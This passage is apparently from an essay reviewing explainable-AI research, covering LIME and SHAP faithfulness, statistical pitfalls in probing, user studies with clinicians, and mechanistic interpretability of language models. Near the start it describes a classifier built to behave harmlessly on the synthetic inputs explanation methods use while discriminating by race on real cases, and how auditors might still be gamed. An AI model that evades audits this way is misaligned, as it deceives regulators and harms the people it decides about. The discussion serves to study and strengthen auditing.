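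The explanations were roughly right about the invented files, on which the classifier did use harmless features. LIME's usual check measures how well the surrogate matches the model on those same files, so it would not have caught the deception. A claim about "applicants near this one" has to be about applicants who could exist.

A table of decisions by race would have shown that the COMPAS classifier discriminated, since race determined every decision it made on a real case. This supports Krishnan's view that auditors should measure discrimination directly. But she also recommends testing models on synthetic data, and a classifier like this one could pass that test if the data were unrealistic.

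Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues at the University of Michigan repeated the COMPAS experiment and then tried combining the two methods. In *SHLIME* (2025), they report that some combinations were substantially better at detecting the hidden bias. That makes this attack harder, though a lender who knew which combination the regulator used could try to design a classifier against it. The methods are vulnerable because they explain a model through unrealistic cases, which a local method could avoid by using only real ones.

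### When explanation methods disagree

Even when developers are honest, two methods often give different explanations of the same output. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84 per cent said they encountered such disagreements in their everyday work. The researchers also developed measures of disagreement and used them to analyse how often it occurs. For example, if LIME names income, debts and postcode as the main reasons for a refusal and SHAP names income, age and debts, the lists share two of three inputs, but only income has the same rank in both.

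The two methods may be making different comparisons. If they are making the same one, an engineer can test them on the model, for instance by changing the postcode to other realistic values and checking whether the refusal stands.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This would spare developers some confusion, but agreement is poor evidence that the explanations are accurate. For example, LIME and SHAP both made the racist classifier built by Slack et al. look harmless.

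### The dead-salmon study

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. If one tests 1,000 places and accepts any result that would occur by chance 1 time in 20, about 50 places will pass even if none of them responds to the photographs.

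*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. As a demonstration, the experimenters fed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. They looked for activity that correlated with whether a review was positive and found many "significant" correlations. They had deliberately left out the statistical correction, and they expect that these weak correlations would not survive it.

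They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. It predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network had never been trained. One likely reason is that a random network still represents different words by different numbers, so the probe can learn which numbers go with words like "awful". The claim that a probe can predict sentiment from this network's activity is therefore true even though the network has not learned to recognise sentiment.

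The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. The p-value, which is small when random networks rarely do as well as the trained one, is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. If 7 out of 100 match the trained network's score, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The study applied this test to three kinds of probe.

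| What the probe predicted | Network | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer did much better | No layer was statistically distinguishable |
| The part of speech of each word | BERT | Layers did better | Only the middle layers did better |
| The latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Even the initial word embeddings did much better | The final layers did clearly better |

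In the geographical test, the randomised networks kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers the model first uses to represent each word. These alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while trained layers preserved the information better. The model had therefore learned something about geography, but much of it was already in the embeddings. Failing to find a difference on film reviews doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and its later layers did show a rising advantage over the random ones.

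All of these experiments concern probes. For methods such as SHAP, the dead-salmon study suggests scoring an explanation by how well it predicts the effects of changing the inputs, then comparing that score with scores from random networks. This could give the wrong answer, because a random network is still a definite function that a good method should explain correctly. If a method explained the trained network and all 100 random ones perfectly, p would be 101/101 = 1, and a perfect explanation would appear no better than chance. Randomised networks are therefore less suitable for testing claims that a certain input affected a certain output than for testing claims about what a network has learned. Adebayo's test avoids this difficulty by comparing the maps themselves. The dead-salmon study also allows other comparisons, and calls for researchers to report which one they chose.

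Beyond random networks, the study considers it a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, in which case better statistics can't single out one of them. It asks researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and then to report every explanation that fits. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly asks for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but adds no experiments.

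Answering objections by claiming less has a drawback, because a narrower claim is easier to make true, and its truth is therefore weaker evidence that it describes how the network works. The study proves that, when some explanation fits perfectly, removing questions never reduces the number of perfect explanations and can increase it. In the absolute-value network, for example, only a question about negative inputs can distinguish x from |x|.

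### Rules from LIME on three credit datasets

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) measured faithfulness by using explanations as predictions. They mainly wanted to know how a lender could give exact reasons for refusals without letting competitors copy its model. Each of their models was a set of if-then rules that refused anyone who satisfied at least one. For comparison, they converted LIME's output into rules of the same form.

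LIME's false positive rate was 19.78 per cent on credit data from FICO, 15.71 per cent on German credit data and 3.33 per cent on a set of loan applications. A "positive" here is a refusal, so by the usual definition the rate is the share of applicants approved by the model who still match an explanation for a refusal.

The false positive rate is the share of approved applicants who match an explanation for refusal, which is easily confused with the share of matching applicants whom the model approved. Suppose a model approves 500 out of 1,000 applicants, and 100 of those 500 match an explanation for refusal. The false positive rate is 20 per cent. If 400 refused applicants also match, the explanations are wrong for 100 of the 500 people who match, which is also 20 per cent. If only 100 refused applicants match, the explanations are wrong for half of the people who match, but the false positive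 rate is still 20 per cent.

The measure also seems to pool the explanations, so an approved applicant counts as an error if she matches any of them. The total could then be large even if each explanation were wrong about very few people. The lowest figure comes from a test set of only 96 applicants, so it represents at most three people.

LIME's conditions are not meant to be sufficient for a refusal, and Zhong and colleagues say they had to "coerce" it into the comparison. Their figures are good evidence against using LIME's output as a rule for other applicants, but weaker evidence about using it as a list of influences on one decision. They do not show that local rules in general fail, because the comparison did not include Anchors, which LIME's inventors designed to work as rules.

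Zhong and colleagues' own explanations had no false positives, but this follows from their definition of a faithful explanation. Such an explanation must include every condition of a rule that the applicant satisfied, and it may include others. Suppose the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. "Your income is below $5,000 and you are 20 or younger" then counts as faithful, since the model refuses everyone who fits that description. A 20-year-old might wait a year and apply again, which wouldn't help her. The extra condition is there to hide the real rule from competitors.

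### A few local models in place of many

The failures so far come from particular formulas, methods of generating artificial cases, or uses of the results. The objection to local explanation in general would be stronger if models typically behaved so irregularly that every short description of their behavior held for only a few people.

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, found much more regularity than that. They had noticed that a local explanation made for one case often works about as well for many others. Their procedure starts with a large set of local models, usually 500, and records the error of each on every case. It selects the most useful model, then repeatedly adds the one that improves the selection most, until it has a small set. Choosing one at a time may not produce the best possible set, but if the aim is to cover as many cases as possible within a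 given error, a theorem guarantees that five models chosen this way will cover at least 67 per cent as many cases as the best five could.

They tested the procedure on twelve datasets. On several of them, five local models imitated the original model's outputs on new cases about as well as all 500, and sometimes better. In one test, they generated the data from four linear rules, and the procedure recovered rules close to the originals. In another, they explained a model that predicts whether a quark or a gluon produced a spray of particles. Four local models were enough, and their weights agreed with physical theory, which predicts, for example, that wider sprays are more likely to come from gluons.

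This is the best experimental evidence here that a local explanation can cover a useful number of cases. The mathematical results prove that some functions cannot be explained by short local explanations, but these experiments suggest that many models trained on real tabular data are easier to explain. Five local models that together imitate the whole model are also a global surrogate, so Rudin's dilemma applies to the set.

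The results have other limits. To explain a new case, the procedure finds the most similar case in the training data and uses that case's local model, so an applicant gets no simple description of the group her explanation covers. On the Adult dataset, a single linear model for everyone had a lower average error on new cases than the full sets of local models, although it came within the permitted error for only about 60 per cent of cases. If many local models fit the same applicant about equally well, they may also give different weights to her income and debts.

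### Surrogates that can bend

LIME's errors might come from its use of a linear function. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, instead used MARS, which joins straight pieces at bends and so can follow a curve. They also generated nearby cases directly from a ball around the person's file, whereas LIME scatters them widely and gives distant ones less weight. They tested the new method on five datasets and three kinds of model, using 50,000 generated cases to measure the typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the model's.

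The new method's error was on average 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement came from how it samples cases. An existing method called LEMON uses the same sampling but keeps the linear function, and its error was already 47 per cent lower than LIME's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, because the test cases came from the distribution on which the other two had trained. Shrestha and colleagues claim the lowest error in every setting, but LEMON did better in two entries of their results. They say that MARS is about as easy to interpret as a linear model, but they did not test this.

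The size of the neighbourhood made an even bigger difference. These are the typical errors for a neural network on the credit dataset, where 0.01 is one percentage point:

| Width of neighbourhood | LIME | LEMON | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

In the smallest neighbourhood, even LIME was off by only about 3 percentage points. At its default width it was off by 65 points, which is worse than always answering "50 per cent", since that can't be off by more than 50. The new method, which allows a nonlinear surrogate, was still off by 31 points.

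For this network, local explanation worked well very close to a person's file, but all three versions failed further away. More flexible surrogates might do better over the wider region but would be harder to read.

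## Experiments with people who use explanations

The claim that a MARS surrogate is as easy to interpret as a straight line is about readers, so no test on the model can show whether it is true. The same applies to any claim that an explanation helps a certain person do a certain task, because that depends on what the person notices, what they already know and how much time they have. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers need to give it to some people and not to others, and compare how well they do the task.

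An explanation could help people in at least four ways. They may feel that they understand the model, be able to predict its output, rely on it more when it is right, or catch more of its errors. A questionnaire can measure the feeling of understanding, but measuring the other three requires a task with checkable answers.

Overall accuracy can hide changes in how often people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether the borrower will repay in 80 of 100 loan files. Without explanations, a clerk follows it on 70 of those 80 and overrules it on 8 of the 20 it gets wrong, so she is right 78 times. With explanations, she follows it on 78 of the 80 but overrules only 2 of its mistakes, so she is right 80 times. Her accuracy has risen by two points, but she catches only a quarter as many of the model's errors, which is a worse result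 if the lender employed her to catch them.

### Clear and opaque models of apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured three of these outcomes separately in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, or a black box. On ordinary apartments all the models gave the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation differed.

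To test whether people caught errors, the researchers used apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the models priced far too high. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the models added $1,050,000 to the price for the bathrooms alone.

| Experiment | People | Predicting the model's output | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on unusual apartments |
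|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Best with the clear two-input model | No significant difference between the clear two-input model and the eight-input black box | Worse with clear models on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2. Prices scaled down to US levels | 750 | Same result | Same result | Same result |
| 3. People made their own estimates first | 1,000 | Not tested | Same result | No significant difference |
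| 4. Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | 800 | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with the clear model, but no significant difference among people who saw the warning |

Simulatability therefore brought neither of the other benefits. People who could see how the model worked adjusted its predictions for ordinary apartments as much as people who could not, although copying the predictions would have worked better on average.

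Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people also had to guess the model's prediction before estimating the price themselves. Those with a clear model guessed well, which may have fixed too high a price in their minds. The later experiments support the distraction explanation, since the harm disappeared when people had studied each apartment beforehand or received a warning. In the first two experiments, the people shown the most information, a clear model with eight inputs, had the worst results for predicting the model, following it and estimating prices, though the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards.

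The researchers could easily see from the model's weights that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments around this weakness. Seeing the weights helped these experts look for faults, but it made laypeople less likely to notice one while pricing an apartment.

### What explanations add to predictions

Many later experiments measured a simpler outcome, the share of correct decisions. Haag (2026) combined 33 of them in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, and reported the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

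People who received an AI system's predictions with explanations did better than people with no help (g = 0.52, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but that difference includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. Compared with people who received predictions alone, the gain was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one with no help about 64 per cent of the time, and one with predictions alone about 53 per cent of the time.

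Even the smaller figure may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain over predictions alone was 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The gain did not differ significantly between explanations that listed important inputs, gave counterfactuals or showed similar cases.

Haag's comparison also helps interpret a more encouraging result about generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone (g = 0.53), and the gain was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This gain is again measured against people who had no AI, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using better systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.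 In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

Most experiments may give people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero.

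This is a plausible reason to doubt the more discouraging results, since nobody can learn which explanations to distrust without finding out which predictions were wrong. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, and only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Whether users get feedback also depends on where the system is used. A radiologist may learn the result of a biopsy within days, but a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

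### Trials with clinicians

Some of the best results for explanations come from medicine. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent balanced accuracy with an AI system's predictions and 82.7 per cent when they also had explanations. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease.) The effect size was 0.29, larger than Haag's average. But 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations and 20 did worse, so the average is a poor guide to how explanations would affect any one of them.

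Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to see GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues report that accuracy with the reasoning was 7.2 per cent higher than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.040) and 9.7 per cent higher than with the list. According to a trade-press summary, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, the list made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors are used to seeing diagnoses in that form.

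The radiologists could check GPT-4's reasoning against the images and the patient's history, so the reasoning could help them even if it did not describe how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis.

Less experienced people may be unable to make such checks. *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior medical students significantly less accurate. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanations.

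But expertise doesn't always make explanations more useful. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that in a study of skin diagnosis, laypeople became more accurate with AI, largely by deferring to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether those were right or wrong. Primary care clinicians were not misled by incorrect advice, but they did best with the AI's prediction and no explanation. Digital Health Insights (2026), describing what appears to be the same study, warns that explanations may persuade people simply by being there.

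### The illusion of understanding

An explanation produces an illusion of understanding when it makes people more confident without making them more accurate. The laypeople in the skin study seem to have been prone to this illusion, because they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague explanation gives readers little to disagree with, since a statement like "the lesion has several concerning features" fits almost any lesion. Readers can check a more specific claim, such as "the left edge is ragged," against the picture.

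*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) distinguishes feeling that one understands a system from actually understanding it. People with explanation interfaces felt they understood the system better and trusted it more, which partly accounted for their relying on it too much. People who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered made better decisions with the system. These are correlations, and more capable people may simply have done better on both the test and the decisions. Still, they are a good reason not to accept a questionnaire about how well people feel they understand a system as evidence that they do.

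*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes this danger in medicine as the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates trust that the system doesn't deserve. Researchers nonetheless often report higher trust as a benefit. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence. Higher trust is an improvement only if the clinicians had trusted the system too little before.

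The review also found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, but this may not show that the trust was justified, because many of these studies compared doctors before and after they received AI help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with an AI system that included saliency maps, and the system's predictions could account for some or all of the gain.

Researchers could test for the illusion of understanding by giving some participants an explanation made for a different case. If these participants rate their understanding as highly as those given the correct explanation, the ratings don't measure how well people understand the model.

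### How much a decision could gain

Even an accurate explanation can't improve a decision that people already make as well as the evidence allows. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, therefore recommend measuring how much the decisions could improve before testing an explanation on people. They first specify the possible facts, the available actions and a score for each combination. In their medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores 0.5 either way.

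Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. Doctors who know only this should biopsy nobody, for an average score of 0.50. An ideal reader of the scans could pick out 40 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. A biopsy for each of these gives an average of (30 × 1 + 60 × 0.5)/100 = 0.60. Guo and colleagues define three measures, which the table applies to this invented case:

| Measure | What it compares | Example |
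|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | The best possible use of the scans, against knowing only how common the disease is | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value | The best possible use of the scans, against the best possible use of the decisions doctors make without the explanation | 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 |
| Behavioural value | Doctors with the explanation, against doctors without it | 0.56 − 0.55 = 0.01 |

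Researchers who measured only the last row would find a gain of 0.01 and might dismiss the explanation. The first row shows that even perfect use of the scans would gain only 0.10, and the second row shows that doctors' existing decisions already contain most of the useful information. Some of the remaining shortfall comes from doctors not making the best use of what they know.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a case and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both, because such a reader could extract everything relevant from the case itself. If an explanation improves people's decisions, it does so by helping them use information they failed to extract on their own, for instance by directing them to a part of a scan they would have missed.

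They then re-analysed two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME heatmaps, which highlighted words in the review, raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (interval 7 to 13). Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (interval 3 to 10). Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with the information LIME provided about the model. Perhaps people read a marked-up review more carefully.

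In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that almost none of the explanations contained useful information that people's own decisions lacked, so there was little reason to expect them to improve accuracy.

The method suits a doctor deciding on a biopsy because someone can say what the right answer was and how much each mistake matters. It is harder to apply to a refused loan applicant who wants to contest the decision. She may value knowing the reasons even if the refusal stands, but a score for correct decisions would not include that value.

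### Whether interpretability is a property of the user

Interpretability, in the sense of whether an explanation helps or misleads people, is a relation between an explanation, a reader and a task. The reader matters, since laypeople and clinicians in the skin study responded differently to AI explanations. The presentation also matters, since participants in the apartment experiments were randomly assigned to different versions, so differences between the groups came from the presentation.

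Grote also judges opacity by the purposes it obstructs, but he doesn't think every group needs its own explanation of the model. He thinks patients would be better served by general information about how a system works, given on a consent form or by their doctor, because charts and statistical summaries burden them too much.

Naming an audience and a purpose answers the objection that "interpretability" has no clear meaning well, since anyone can then test whether an explanation helps those people do that task. It at most partly answers the objection that nobody needs interpretability, because other tools might help the same people more. It doesn't answer the objection that explanations misdescribe the model. Even the random heatmaps helped people spot deceptive reviews, though they described nothing about the model. A company that wants to say its explanations are both useful and true has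 to test them on people and on the model.

The company might also choose its audience after seeing the results. As with the dead salmon, enough tests will produce a false success. If the company tests five separate groups with a 1-in-20 threshold, a worthless explanation has about a 23 per cent chance of appearing to help at least one of them. To prevent this, the company should name the group and the task in advance, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did.

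### What a null result in one task shows about others

A single null result refutes the claim that making a model clearer always helps people use it, but it is much weaker evidence that explanations won't help with a different task.

How much a null result tells us depends partly on the size of the experiment. The first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had enough participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 in how closely people followed the model, but it could easily have missed a difference of $10,000. Haag's meta-analysis can rule out more. Its interval ends at 0.16, so a large average benefit over predictions alone is unlikely in classification tasks like the ones it covers. But an average near zero could still combine real gains in some tasks with losses in others.

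How much a null result counts against explanations also depends on whether people had room to improve. The null results for product reviews are weak grounds for judging explanations in tasks where people often miss what the evidence shows. A failure to improve judgements of deceptive reviews would have been stronger evidence against explanations, because people were poor at that task without them.

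The apartment experiments are even weaker evidence about engineers who look for faults in a model before anyone uses it. An engineer can study the weights for a week and test the model on any apartment she chooses, whereas the participants had to price one apartment after another with the weights in front of them. A trial with planted faults, like the one proposed for loan auditors, would be a better test for engineers.

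## Studies of the mechanisms inside networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a network's behaviour by the causal role of its internal parts. Besides reading the network's weights, they can switch off or alter some of these parts and record what happens to the output. So far, their results cover particular parts and behaviours rather than whole networks.

### Four conditions on a mechanistic explanation

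*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the larger software system around it. The network in a chat assistant only assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Other software picks a token, and may also search the web or combine several networks. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, so a convenient idealisation doesn't qualify. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the chain of causes from input to output without gaps. Shark attacks and ice cream sales may rise and fall together, but neither explains the other. An explanation is falsifiable if some experiment could prove it wrong. For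 example, if a group of neurons carries an applicant's income, changing those neurons should change whatever depends on income.

The small tree that imitates a lender's network fails these conditions even if it matches every output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching outputs behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's activity layer by layer, over a stated set of inputs. An explanation of the absolute-value network would have to describe what its neurons do as well as its outputs.

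They also adopt Jacqueline Harding's three tests for whether a pattern of activity represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information, and researchers must be able to make the network misrepresent the thing by altering the pattern. A probe that predicts sentiment from a network's activity tests only whether the activity carries information about sentiment.

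The study of mechanisms inside networks depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no human could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that it is true, and they leave its exact formulation to later work.

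A claim about one behaviour requires only that people can understand the concepts involved in that behaviour, which is less than the weak form of the conjecture requires. Individual results could therefore be true even if the conjecture is false. But researchers can succeed only where the concepts are understandable, so their successes are poor evidence that the rest of a network is understandable too.

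### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

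Individual neurons don't help much in deciding between these, because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers therefore built a replacement model, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Language models like Haiku contain attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. The researchers trained a substitute for the neuron layers, made of 30 million units called features. The training penalised differences from the original layers' outputs and having many features active at once. As a result, only a small fraction are active at any position in the text, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

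In a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms to make up the difference and copy the attention patterns from the original. The patched version then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but because it is built to do so, the match is no evidence that the two use the same mechanism. They compare the patched version to an approximation of a function near one point, like the one a gradient gives.

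Next comes the attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affect each other and the answer. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A = a × w

where a is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection from s to t. If a "Dallas" feature has activity 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the parts that most affect the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

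In the finished graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which works alongside this two-step route.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself.

| Change made to Haiku | Result |
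|---|---|
| Inhibit the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit the "capital" features | The "say a capital" features weaken, and the "Texas" features barely change |
| Inhibit the "say a capital" features | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

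Lindsey and colleagues found the California features in a separate prompt about Oakland. The swap is the most convincing result, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin". They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, since the procedure holds activity in the earlier layers at the altered values. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

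The experiment supports the claim that, on this prompt, Haiku's answer depends partly on an intermediate step that represents Texas, but it doesn't show that Haiku takes this step for every city.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 35 per cent for the same research, but the lower figure is Lindsey and colleagues' own estimate. It is a rough count of how often they were satisfied, on prompts they chose themselves.

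The model may also work differently on the prompts where the method succeeds than on those where it fails. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it sometimes activated features for the final word of a line before starting the line, and changing those features changed how the line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word. An engineer who understands 25 graphs out of 100 can't assume that the model handles the other 75 prompts the same way.

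### The Jacobian lens

A more recent study from Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The title alludes to a theory of consciousness, but the study takes no position on whether models have experiences. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, finds for each token in the model's vocabulary the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the lens starts from

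J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand prompts. This separates a general readiness to say a word from the use of that word in one particular text.

When a Claude model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the researchers replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" one, and the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. A single edit couldn't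 have changed all four answers if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

The study also found that these patterns hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. So an explanation of a small share of the activity can cover most of what matters for one kind of task.

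Gurnee and colleagues believe the lens captures the underlying structure only "approximately and incompletely". In its basic form, the lens misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

Anthropic was studying its own models, though it invited outside comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the report changed during their discussions with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions. Their questioning was useful scrutiny but not an independent replication. Anthropic has released code that lets others try the method on openly available models.

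### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that researchers identify as producing a behaviour. Méloux and co-authors objected in a 2025 paper that several circuits may fit the same behaviour equally well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues count that paper among the significant critiques of the field.

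Suppose, for example, that a lender's network passes a warning about high debts through two layers of three neurons each. Every neuron in the first layer detects high debts, every neuron in the second responds if any neuron in the first is active, and the network refuses the loan if any neuron in the second is active. One neuron from each layer is enough to produce the refusal, so there are nine minimal circuits (3 × 3). An engineer who switched off one neuron at a time would see no change and might conclude that none of the six mattered.

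Researchers' tools can also affect which mechanism they find. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of replacement model on the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…". In the first kind, each feature contributes to a single layer, and the resulting graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The second kind, which the Dallas study also used, lets each feature contribute to many layers, and its graph collapsed those steps into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model contains that chain, the shorter graph is inaccurate.

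Williams and colleagues reply that researchers shouldn't assume there is "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is more real than the others. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, and that researchers can measure their own explanations against it.

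I think the pluralist reply works for circuits that differ only in their level of detail. It helps less when two circuits predict different results from the same intervention, because at least one of them must be wrong. An engineer can run the intervention to find out which. In the lender's network, each of the nine circuits would produce the refusal with the other four neurons switched off, so it would be false to call any one of them "the reason" for the refusal. The objection therefore refutes claims to have found the only circuit, but not claims to have found a sufficient one.

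### Whether the categories come from the investigator

Pafla and colleagues doubt that the parts in these explanations belong to the network. They use the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's term "ontological wall" for the limits set by the categories that people bring to a subject. The danger is what Smith calls an inscription error, in which people impose their own categories on a system and then mistake them for discoveries about it.

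The Dallas study leaves plenty of room for this error, because people grouped the features and named the groups. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas, which the label conceals. The Jacobian lens is even more open to it, because it can only return items from the model's vocabulary. Its readings would consist of familiar words and word fragments whatever the network contained.

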